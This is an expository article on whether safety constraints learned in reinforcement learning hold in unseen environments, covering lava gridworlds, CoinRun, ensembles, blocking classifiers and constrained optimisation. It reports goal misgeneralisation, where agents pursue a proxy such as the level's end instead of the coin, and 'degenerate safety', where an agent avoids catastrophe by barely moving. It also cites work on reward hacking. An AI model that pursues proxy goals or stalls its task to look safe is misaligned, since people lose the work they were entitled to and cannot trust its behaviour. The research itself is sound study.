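# Generalisation of safety constraints to unseen environments in reinforcement learning

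## What it means for a safety constraint to hold in a new environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, under which the total reward tends to be high. In robotics, driving or medicine, a high reward is often not enough. A delivery robot, for example, should arrive quickly without running into anyone, and safe reinforcement learning expresses the requirement to avoid collisions as a constraint. The agent usually learns to respect the constraint in one set of environments, most of them simulated, and then has to work in others, where it may violate the constraint even if it stays within the limit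 in every training environment.

### Reward, cost and budget

An environment here means one specific world, with a layout, dynamics (the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action), a reward and a cost. The cost is a number, separate from the reward, that the agent receives after an unsafe step. A hazard is a state or action that produces a cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of simulated robot tasks, assigns a cost when the agent touches a pillar, enters a marked zone, knocks a fragile vase out of place or moves too fast.

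Write J_r(π) for the total reward that policy π collects in an episode on average, and J_c(π) for its average total cost. The designer chooses a budget d, the most expected cost the policy may incur. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is then the problem

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Policies that satisfy the inequality are feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest reward. Each kind of hazard can have its own cost and budget.

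Papers differ in how they add up the cost. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) uses the common discounted sum, which multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts about 0.13 times as much as one at the start. The undiscounted sum is easier to interpret, since a budget of 10 allows ten units of cost per episode on average.

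With either sum, J_c(π) is an average over the trajectories that the policy and environment produce together, so J_c(π, e), with e for the environment, would be more accurate notation. A measurement, or even a proof, that J_c(π, e) ≤ d in one environment is little evidence that the constraint holds in another unless the two environments are related.

### New environments, new episodes and practice

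To test whether a constraint holds in new environments, researchers split environments the way supervised learning splits data, training the agent on one set and using the other only for evaluation. An unseen environment is one that supplied no training data. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk and colleagues (2021) formalise this by giving every environment an index, such as a random seed or a list of physical parameters, which stays fixed within an episode. Training draws its indices from one set and testing from another. They call the result a contextual Markov decision process and shorten it to CMDP, which is also the abbreviation for constrained Markov decision process. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, the usual protocol is to train on 200 levels of a game and evaluate on the full range.

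A new environment is a harder test of a safety constraint than a new episode in the same environment. A new episode changes the random events, and perhaps the starting position, but the walls, hazards and friction stay the same, so a policy can pass by memorising them. The distinction between a new environment and a new episode depends partly on how the problem is described. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on small grids that differ only in where things start, and they note that all the grids could equally be described as initial states of a single environment. Their test still measures generalisation because the training and test grids do not overlap.

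An unseen environment may still be in distribution. Kenton and colleagues, for example, drew their training and test grids from the same distribution. A policy trained in a simulator and then run on a physical robot faces an out-of-distribution environment, and there is no general reason to expect in-distribution results to carry over to it.

It also matters whether the agent may adapt to the new environment. In zero-shot deployment, it gets no practice and no parameter updates there. Kenton and colleagues, for example, allow a single episode in each unseen grid. Agents can also adapt without changing their network's weights. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies policies with fixed parameters that take the record of earlier episodes as input and improve from one episode to the next. A policy with memory that only reacts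 to what it meets during its first episode still counts as zero-shot under Kirk and colleagues' definition.

An agent needs evidence to adapt, and in some tasks it gets that evidence by having an accident. In the navigation tasks of Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, hazards are hidden until the robot touches them, so it first learns about them by incurring cost. Their formal goal is to keep expected cost within the budget in every episode of the deployment, including the first, which is stricter than keeping the average across episodes within the budget. This is a sensible goal when a touch uses up one unit of a budget, but if the first touch destroys the robot, there is no second episode in which to do better.

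### A grid with lava, changed in five ways

Kenton and colleagues used a 5×5 grid with one lava cell and one goal cell, in which an episode ends when the agent reaches either cell or after fifty steps. They gave a reward of −1 for lava, but suppose instead that lava incurs a cost of 1 and does not affect the reward. Suppose also that there is only one training layout, with the agent at the left end of the middle row, the goal at the right end and the lava halfway between. The shortest safe route takes six moves: up, right four times, down. A longer one takes eight, going up twice, along the top row and down twice. Both have zero cost in training, so the constraint excludes neither, and any preference for speed selects the six-move route. Many policies are equally safe in training, and the agent picks among them for reasons unrelated to safety.

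If the lava is one cell higher, the third move of the memorised route ends in it, so the agent needs to locate the lava in its current observation and steer accordingly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) includes a test of this kind, the lava world, in which the agent trains on one layout and the safe crossing shifts by one cell at test time. The paper describes two kinds of solution, a policy that senses the lava and reacts to it, and a policy that doesn't react but follows the path that kept the greatest distance from lava in training. In the 5×5 grid, the second policy takes the top row, which is safe if the lava shifts by one cell but not if it shifts by two.

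**The floor becomes slippery.** Suppose the layout is unchanged, but one move in five now goes sideways, with an equal chance of going to either side. A step to the right from the cell above the lava then ends in the lava one time in ten, although the agent did not choose to go there. A fixed script of moves does worse, because a slip on the first move puts the agent in the lava by the third unless it slips again. The agent needs to keep a margin, as it would along the top row, where no single slip is fatal. It also needs to recognise when it needs one. A picture of the grid does not show slipperiness, so the agent can only infer it from how its moves turn out.

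If the lava is invisible, the agent can avoid it only by remembering where it has touched lava before or by relying on a prior idea of where lava tends to lie. On a first visit it has no such memory, and standing still is the only way to be certain of never touching lava. A harder version of Kenton and colleagues' grid poses a milder form of this problem, because the agent sees only the 3×3 block around it but can uncover the rest by moving.

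**The lava changes colour.** The information is still in the observation, but in another form. If every lava cell in training was red, then "avoid red" and "avoid lava" fit the training data equally well, and an agent that learned the first will walk into purple lava. It needs features that indicate danger regardless of colour, which it is unlikely to learn from data in which red and danger always occur together.

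**A new kind of hazard appears.** Suppose some cells now hold deep water, which also incurs cost but which the agent never met in training. Kenton and colleagues deliberately exclude this case and ask whether an agent can avoid dangers consistent with those it has already experienced. Knowledge about water has to come from something other than past accidents, perhaps a designer, human demonstrations or a rule to keep away from anything unfamiliar. That rule would also keep the agent away from harmless cells, because it cannot tell from the observation alone whether a purple cell is repainted lava, a new hazard or a carpet. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly reports that one set of encouraging results applies to the hazards in the evaluation and does not establish safety against others.

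Whether a hazard in a new location counts as the same hazard or a new one depends on the modeller. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) also uses a grid with lava, but treats lava on each tile as a separate class of event. Lava on one tile stands for a dog running in front of a car, and lava on the next stands for a patch of ice. Under this classification, an agent learns nothing about one tile from experience with its neighbour.

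Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort such changes by the part of the interaction that differs. Moving the lava alters the initial state, a slippery floor alters the dynamics, and invisible or purple lava alters the observation. A new hazard is closest to a change in their reward mechanism, since their scheme has no separate cost. They also include changes in how the policy is implemented, for instance when engineers run it at lower numerical precision. Across the benchmarks they examined and their own gridworld experiments, the ranking of methods depended on which component changed, and no method did best under every change. A claim that a method is "robust to distribution shift" can therefore be assessed only if the shift is specified. Even their categories can be too coarse for safety,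 because better features could in principle deal with purple lava but not with lava that is absent from the observation.

### Losing competence and losing safety

An agent in an unseen grid can fail by running out its fifty steps, which is a loss of competence, or by entering the lava, which is a loss of safety. Kenton and colleagues call the first an acceptable failure and the second a catastrophe, an unsafe event that nobody can undo, and they report the two rates separately. (Their agents, when they failed to reach the goal, often ended in the lava.)

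An average return does not distinguish breaking a safety constraint from failing at the task. In the lava world of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, two standard algorithms reached average returns of −72.5 and −78.5 on the shifted layouts, where Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put the best attainable return at roughly 40. Those averages include both agents that ran straight at the lava and agents that bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Çağatan and Zhao also tested four language models on the lava world without training them on it, and the models' average scores ranged from about −55 to −7. In one episode GPT-5-mini misread the map, placing itself level with the safe gap when it was still beneath a lava tile, and moved up into the lava. A failure of competence can therefore cause a safety violation, even though the two are different outcomes.

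A catastrophe rate means little without the share of tasks completed, because an agent can avoid catastrophes by barely moving. On simulated driving maps outside the training set, one baseline agent in *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) had a catastrophe rate of only 2%, but its car made almost no forward progress. The paper's term for this is "degenerate safety".

### The safety generalisation gap

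The safety generalisation gap is how much worse a safety measure is in unseen environments than in the training environments. For cost,

gap = (average cost in unseen environments) − (average cost in training environments).

The violation is the amount by which cost in unseen environments exceeds the budget, or zero if it does not. If the budget is 10 and a policy's cost is 8 in training and 14 in unseen environments, the gap between the two costs is 6 and the violation is 4. They differ by 2 because the policy was 2 under budget in training.

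Both the gap and the violation are needed, because either can be small when the other is large. With a cost limit of 10, a policy whose cost rises from 2 in training to 8 in unseen environments has a gap of 6 but no violation. A policy whose cost rises from 13 to 14 has a gap of only 1 but a violation of 4, and it already exceeded the limit in training. Kirk and colleagues criticise the reward version of the gap for a similar reason. A policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, and a small gap can also mean that the test environments happened to be easier.

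Kwon, Lamp and Feng measured the gap in simulated diabetes care, training each policy on one patient and testing it on others. One of their safety measures is the share of time that blood glucose stays in the target range, which must exceed 80%. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard training method, reached 87.3% on training patients and 76.7% on unseen ones. Of that 10.6-point drop, 7.3 points used up the margin above the requirement and 3.3 points fell below it. Another of the eight algorithms compared improved slightly on unseen patients, from 36.7% to 38.8%, so it generalised best when judged by the gap alone, even though it was by far the worst controller.

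An average over environments can misrepresent how widely a policy meets its constraint. With a cost budget of 10, a policy that has a cost of 5 in nine unseen environments and 95 in a tenth has a mean cost of 14, which is over budget even though the policy complies in nine of the ten. If the cost in the tenth is 45 instead, the mean falls to 9 and the policy complies on average, despite costing 4.5 times the budget in that environment. A claim that a constraint "holds in unseen environments" should therefore specify whether it holds in each environment or only on average. In both cases, the figures come from a finite sample, which can miss a rare catastrophe.

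### Average limits and bans on catastrophe

A budget on expected cost limits the average over episodes, which is the wrong quantity to limit for some hazards. Suppose the budget is 10 unsafe steps per episode. One policy takes 10 unsafe steps in every episode, while another takes none in 99 episodes out of 100 and 1,000 in the remaining one. Both average 10, so both satisfy the budget, but the chance that an episode contains any unsafe step is 100% for the first and 1% for the second. The first policy may be tolerable if an unsafe step means brushing against a vase, but if any contact is a disaster, the second is much better, though still not good.

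Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven versions of the constraint. Besides the limit on expected cost, they include a limit on the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state, and limits that must hold with probability one. An inequality connects the first two:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

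It holds because the number of unsafe steps is at least 1 whenever there is an unsafe step. Keeping the expected number below 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of any unsafe step below 1%. The reverse is not true, as the second policy above shows. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who work with humanoid robots and drones, make the same point about collisions: limiting a suitable cost can limit the probability of a collision, but the two formulations are not equivalent. The choice of formulation can change which policies are feasible and which are optimal. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989) found such differences in many nontrivial problems when it compared an average-cost limit that must hold with probability one against a limit on expected average cost.

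The lava grid is a special case because entering lava ends the episode, so an episode's cost is either 0 or 1 and the expected cost equals the probability of catastrophe. A budget of 0.05 allows lava in one episode out of twenty, and a budget of 1 or more excludes nothing. Only a budget of zero bans lava, and under that budget any increase in cost in a new environment violates the constraint. If a policy never enters lava in training but enters it in 3% of unseen episodes, the gap is three percentage points, and the whole gap counts as violation.

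## Regularisation, ensembles and blocking classifiers when training environments are few

An agent trained on a single lava layout can memorise the route, and agents still memorise when they train on hundreds of layouts. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured this with CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The character has to get from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, and dies if it hits an obstacle. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the difference was still noticeable at 16,000. The agents that did best on new levels had trained on a fresh level in every episode, about two million in all.

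### Why agents memorise levels

Memorising a level raises the reward on it, so training encourages memorisation. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the result to speed-running, in which a player repeats a memorised sequence of moves to finish a game as fast as possible. A running jump that is safe on a familiar level may end on an obstacle on a new one, where a careful player would slow down first. The network has to recognise a level to exploit it in this way, perhaps by its background or because it is the only training level with two enemies before the first platform. Bertran and colleagues proved that a policy that ignores such clues can earn less in training than one that uses them, even if it does better on new levels.

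They also derived a limit on the gap:

E|V_train(π) − V(π)| ≤ √(2C² · I / n).

Here V_train(π) is the average reward of policy π on its n training levels, V(π) is its average over all levels the generator can produce, and C is the width of the range in which these values lie. I is the mutual information between the training levels and the policy, roughly how much inspecting the policy would reveal about those levels. The limit tightens as n grows or as the policy depends less on which levels it trained on. The argument requires only a bounded quantity, so it should apply to cost as well as reward. But the limit covers only an average over environments, and it assumes that new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels.

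### Weight penalties, dropout and averaging

Regularisation makes it harder for a network to memorise its training environments. An L2 penalty adds w·Σθ², a small constant w times the sum of the squared network weights, to the training loss. This discourages large weights, which let a network react strongly to a small detail such as a background pattern. Dropout sets each unit's output to zero with some probability at every training step, so the network cannot rely on any one unit.

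Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels with either L2 regularisation or dropout. Both methods narrowed the gap in performance between familiar and new levels. L2 worked best with a weight of 10⁻⁴, and dropout with a probability of 0.1. Dropout had the smaller effect, although those agents trained for twice as long. Making the agent's actions more random during training improved performance on new levels more than either method.

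Bertran and colleagues also trained on 500 levels. They gave 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so an average of 7.5 means the agent reached the coin in three out of four episodes.

| Agent | Average reward, training levels | Average reward, new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| L2 penalty | 9.56 | 7.49 |
| L2 penalty and random patches over the image | 9.36 | 7.99 |
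| Policy ensemble | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited training levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The L2 penalty alone narrowed the gap from 2.27 to 2.07, almost entirely by lowering the training score. The policy ensemble splits the levels into groups and trains one policy per group on top of a shared network. The agent acts on the average of these policies, even while collecting training data, so a shortcut that works in only one group has little influence on its actions.

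These figures do not separate deaths from harmless failures, but episodes lasted only 45 to 50 frames on average. If the game's usual limit of 1,000 steps applied, at most about one episode in twenty could have run out of time, so most of the baseline's failures on new levels were probably deaths.

A simpler ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights, train separately and act on their average output. On training states the networks tend to agree, because the data settle the answer. On unseen states their outputs depend partly on the random start. Suppose each network's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average over N networks then has variance

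ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Adding networks to an ensemble reduces only the error that comes from their independent mistakes. If nine networks each independently have a 10% chance of choosing a fatal move, the chance that at least five choose it is below 0.1%. If they all make the same mistakes in the same places, the chance stays at 10%.

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar result for networks that copy an already trained agent. Under strict assumptions, their bound on the loss in unseen environments has one term that falls as 1/√N and another that depends only on how well the training environments cover the variation in the test environments. They checked this on a simulated robot arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around the target. With four training positions, a single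 network scored 1.17 in training and 0.78 at new positions. Ten networks together scored 0.86 at new positions, and a hundred scored 0.98. Adding four more training positions helped more than adding networks, raising a single network's score to 1.11.

### Lava grids with up to 1,000 layouts

All these experiments measured reward. Kenton and colleagues tested whether dropout and ensembles also reduce catastrophes in their 5×5 lava grids, where the agent receives +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for running out of time. They ran both the Full version, in which the agent sees the whole map, and the harder Reveal version, in which it uncovers the map as it moves.

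Their baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate in the next state. At test time the agent takes the action with the highest Q, so an error in a single estimate can be fatal if it makes stepping into the lava look better than the alternatives.

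The researchers compared this agent with five modified versions of it. One used dropout with probability 0.2. Another averaged the Q-values of nine independently trained networks, and a third chose the action by a vote among the nine networks. The remaining two added a blocking classifier, or blocker, to the single network and to the averaged ensemble. Each DQN trained for a million episodes, and all the agents converged on their training grids.

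The plain DQN still walked into lava in unseen grids, even after training on 1,000 layouts and when it performed perfectly in training. Most of the modified agents had fewer catastrophes, including when they had very few training grids. Kenton and colleagues present the catastrophe rates as curves averaged over nine training runs, which show the agents' ranking more clearly than the exact differences between them. The paper also cites earlier work on similar grids in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 layouts.

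Seeing the whole map helped agents reach the goal more often, but the catastrophe rates in Full and Reveal were similar, so missing information is unlikely to be the main cause of the deaths. The agents often had the lava in view and misjudged the move.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate an unseen grid in which moving left leads into the lava. One of the nine networks gave left the highest value, so an agent using only that network would have died. Another move had a higher average value across the nine networks, and the blocker also flagged moving left.

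### The blocker and its false alarms

The blocker is a second neural network that learns from the agent's accidents in training to recognise fatal moves.

1. While the DQN trains, the program stores every state and action, with a label of 1 if a catastrophe followed and 0 if it did not.
2. After the DQN has finished training, the classifier learns to predict the label. For a predicted probability q and a label y, it minimises −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)], the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier.
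3. In an unseen grid, the DQN ranks its actions by value and the classifier checks the top one. If q exceeds a threshold, 0.5 in the illustrated grid, the blocker rejects the action and checks the next.
4. The agent takes the first action that passes. If none passes, the episode ends.

The classifier has an easier task than the DQN, which may be why it helps. Whether the next step enters lava depends only on the agent's position, the direction of the move and the cell on that side. The Q-value also depends on where the goal and the walls are, so it varies much more between layouts.

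A false alarm occurs when the classifier rejects a harmless move. The agent then takes a detour, or stops altogether if the other moves also fail the check. If the classifier wrongly rejects 5% of safe moves, independently, a six-move route contains at least one rejected move 26% of the time. With more than 100 training grids, the DQN with a blocker had fewer catastrophes than the plain DQN but also solved fewer grids, and Kenton and colleagues suspect false alarms are the reason. In a shorter summary, their research group OATML wrote that the modifications did not harm the share of grids solved, which overstates the blocker's performance. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would miss more lava. The right setting depends on how much worse a death is than an unfinished task.

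The blocker also looks only one step ahead, so no choice of threshold lets it stop an action that makes a catastrophe unavoidable several steps later. One option that can address this is a safety critic, which estimates future cost over many steps.

### CoinRun, where a mistake takes several steps to kill

Kenton and colleagues then used a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only hazard. They trained agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy's action probabilities in small steps. For each number of levels, they trained five agents from different random starts and combined them in two ways, by majority vote over actions and by averaging the numbers from which each policy computes its action probabilities.

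Neither ensemble had significantly fewer catastrophes than a single agent, apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels. Dropout did worse than the baseline, whether the researchers switched it off at test time, as is usual, or left it on and treated the random variation as a kind of ensemble. They report no blocking classifier for CoinRun.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the timing of the danger explains the difference from the grids. In a grid, the agent enters the lava one step after choosing to, so correcting that one choice saves it. In CoinRun, the agent can land in lava about five steps after it jumps, and it cannot control where it lands once it is in the air. To avoid the lava, it has to recognise the danger from the image at take-off.

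OATML suggests another possible reason. The five agents may each have a workable plan, such as jumping early or jumping late, and voting at every step can mix these plans. The character might start a run-up for one jump and then take off at the right moment for another. This matters less in the grids because the character has no momentum. No experiment distinguished between the two explanations.

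The reward may also have contributed. In the grids, lava carried a one-point penalty and a timeout carried none. In CoinRun, both ended the episode with a reward of −5, so the agents had little reason to stop in front of the lava rather than risk a bad jump, except that discounting makes a later penalty count for less.

More recent results fit the idea that early signs of danger matter. *Seeing Before Colliding* tested a method that anticipates danger with a frozen vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. On unseen driving maps with merging traffic, where trouble is visible several steps ahead, the catastrophe rate fell from 41% to 26%. On easier maps, the method's rate was higher than the baseline's, at 35% against 30%.

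### Disagreement as a call for help

An ensemble that does not act more safely may still reveal when it is in danger. PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, a network that estimates the reward still to come. Kenton and colleagues combined the estimates of the five agents into a warning score,

U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are constants that the designer chooses. If U passes a threshold, the agent asks a human to intervene.

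Suppose α = −1 and β = 1, so that a low expected reward and strong disagreement between the estimates both increase the alarm score U. Five estimates of 3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.1 and 2.9 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.14, which gives U ≈ −2.9. Estimates of 4, −3, 3, −4 and 1 have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 3.2, which gives U ≈ 3.0.

The researchers ran the averaged ensemble once on each of 1,000 new levels and checked whether U predicted a catastrophe within the next 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps. For every threshold, they compared the share of catastrophes caught with the share of false alarms. For agents with 10 training levels, including σ in the score gave clearly better one-step predictions than using the mean alone. The benefit of σ shrank with more training levels and longer prediction windows, and catastrophes were much harder to predict ten steps ahead than one.

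In CoinRun, the score worked best when it was already too late to act on it, which limits its use as a warning. If a jump takes five steps to land and the character cannot steer in the air, a human who takes over one step before impact can do nothing. A one-step warning could still be enough for a car whose brakes work almost at once or a robot that can freeze in place.

### Randomness that keeps the agent away from hazards

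Cobbe and colleagues found that making actions more random worked better than L2 regularisation or dropout, and it can also keep an agent away from hazards. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. The agent maximises its reward minus a penalty for failures, plus the entropy of its action probabilities multiplied by a constant called the temperature.

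The entropy bonus discourages the agent from standing next to a hazard. In a grid with four moves, a policy can have an entropy of up to ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Beside a cliff, only three moves are safe, so a policy that never falls can have an entropy of at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The agent therefore prefers places where more moves are safe, and this preference strengthens as the temperature rises. After training, the agent can take its most likely action in each state and still follow the wider route. On the slippery lava grid, the bonus would favour the path along the top row.

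Massiani and colleagues trained agents without any disturbance, then added random noise to their actions, which amounts to a change in the dynamics. They counted how often each agent avoided failure in 100 episodes. One task was to balance a pendulum without letting it tip past 90°, with a reward for leaning it towards 40°. The other was to control a one-legged hopping robot. Higher temperatures let agents withstand stronger noise in both tasks but reduced the reward. The pendulum stayed closer to upright, and the robot hopped more slowly or, in some cases, stood still.

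At a high enough temperature, the bonus for variety outweighs any fixed failure penalty and the agent becomes less safe, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature. Unlike most work on regularisation, these experiments measured failures as well as reward, but they changed only the noise and did not test the robots on new layouts or hazards.

### Cues that always occur together

When all the lava in training is red, regularisation cannot reliably select "avoid lava" over "avoid red". An L2 penalty depends only on the size of the weights, so it favours the rule that needs smaller ones, which is plausibly "avoid red".

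*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with a goal instead of a hazard. Agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels, far more than the number at which memorisation is severe, and the coin was always at the right end. When the coin was moved to random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently through new levels, but they generally ignored it and carried on to the end wall. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but acts as if it had a different goal.

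In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that cycled through three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the path. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was skilled at staying alive.

In another experiment, closer to recoloured lava, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. Some learned systems depend less on colour. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a safety filter for robot manipulation scored 82% on one measure with blocks in unseen colours, and 72% when the shapes were new too. Language-model agents can also pick up misleading cues, and those in *Spurious Tool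 Use* (2026) learned to call tools in response to them.

An ensemble is unlikely to help here, because its members tend to make the same mistake. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several training runs with different random starts. In the variance formula, ρ is then close to 1, so averaging removes almost none of the variance. The networks would also disagree little, so σ would be too low to reveal the mistake.

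The mean could also fail. Langosco and colleagues examined the value function on 950 images and found high values near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. They also built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The value function was highest just before the wall, yet the agent kept going right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. The policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin.

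*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help improves an agent's performance in this situation. The agent had trained with the coin at the end, and it could ask an expert agent, trained with moved coins, to choose its next action. Asking when it was unsure which action to take helped it collect more coins than it did without help, but it mostly asked at the end wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough. Asking when a detector flagged unusual observations worked about as well as asking at random.

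To find out what a better rule would need, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on levels with moved coins to decide when to call the expert. The helper that saw the game image called the expert in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The helper that saw only the agent's internal features called in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. The agent's network had apparently not encoded the coin. If a lava-avoiding network likewise encodes only colour, no warning rule based on its internal features can detect purple lava by its shape.

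### How many counterexamples training needs

Training data that break the link between the cues do help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

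*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training may produce a policy that follows the wrong cue if that cue leads to bad behaviour in too few training levels. Let f be the share of such levels, and scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always follows the wrong cue loses at most 1 in these levels and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most f below the best. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best and f ≤ ε, it may stop at this one. In the paper's maze experiments, with ordinary training on randomly sampled levels, the share needed to avoid such a policy was about 1% in one task and about 10% in two others.

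The same arithmetic applies to a cost budget. Suppose 2% of training grids contain purple lava instead of red, entering lava incurs a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.05. A policy that avoids red lava but walks into purple lava whenever it can has an expected cost of at most 0.02, which is within the budget. In a building where all the lava is purple, its cost could be 1 per episode.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the necessary share by choosing training levels according to regret, the difference between the best attainable reward in a level and what the current policy earns there. A policy that ignores cheese that has been moved has high regret in the levels that expose the mistake, so the method replays those levels more often. In the maze where the cheese usually sat in one corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when only 1% of levels placed it elsewhere, while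 ordinary training failed. But the method depends on good estimates of the best attainable reward. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method that had to estimate it from experience did worse than ordinary training.

Replaying levels cannot help if the training distribution contains no revealing levels. One of the methods also edits levels to make new ones, and it succeeded even in this case, provided that the edits could move the cheese out of the corner. For this to work with purple lava, someone would first have to give the level generator a way to change the lava's colour.

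## Constrained optimisation and what its budget guarantees

When the reward includes a penalty for lava, like the −1 in Kenton and colleagues' grids, the designer sets the size of that penalty before training starts. If it is too small, the agent takes risks whenever they raise its expected reward, and if it is too large, the agent may hardly move. A designer usually has a better idea of how many accidents are tolerable than of which penalty will keep the agent within that limit. Constrained optimisation therefore starts from the limit, called the budget, and adjusts the penalty or the policy updates during training.

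### Learning the price of cost

The most common approach folds the reward and the constraint into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ, called the multiplier, is the price of each unit of cost above the budget. To see how this expression relates to the original problem, fix a policy and choose the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so λ = 0 gives the minimum and L equals J_r(π). If the policy is over budget, L falls without limit as λ grows. The problem

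maximise over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

therefore excludes every policy that breaks the budget and ranks the others by reward, just as the CMDP does.

In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It changes the policy to increase L at the current price, then measures the average cost of recent episodes and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. Suppose the budget is 10, η is 0.05 and λ starts at 0.5. If episodes cost 30 on average, λ rises to 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5. If the next policy costs only 6, λ falls to 1.5 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.3.

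Lagrangian methods make an action more likely when A_r − λA_c is positive, where λ is the multiplier on cost and A_r and A_c are the action's reward and cost advantages. An advantage is how much more reward, or cost, the action brings than the policy's average in that state. A shortcut with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1.5 scores 1.25 when λ is 0.5. If λ then rises to 1.5 and settles back to 1.3, the score falls to −0.25 and returns to 0.05, so training first encourages the shortcut, then discourages it, then has little effect on it. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard baseline, is PPO with this combined score in place of the reward advantage.

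*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the multiplier λ and the policy can oscillate. The policy violates the constraint while λ is catching up, and λ may then overshoot and make the agent too cautious. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this instability as widely recognised even with a single multiplier. PID Lagrangian methods reduce it by also adjusting λ according to the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop that a controller has to keep steady, and derives both the basic update and the PID version as special cases of its own controller.

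A budget of zero (d = 0) causes a further problem: because cost cannot be negative, the basic update can raise λ but never lower it. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report in *SB-TRPO* that under zero-cost constraints, Lagrangian methods often produce policies that are either unsafe or too cautious to complete the task, depending on the size of the penalty.

### Building the constraint into each update

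Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) does not carry a price from one update to the next. Starting from the current policy π_k, it looks for the policy that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d and D(π_k, π) ≤ δ.

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities of two policies differ. Keeping it below δ means that data from the old policy can be used to predict the new policy's reward and cost fairly well. If no policy this close to the current one meets the budget, CPO's update reduces cost as fast as possible, without regard to reward. In practice, CPO uses linear approximations of J_r and J_c, so an update can slightly exceed the budget.

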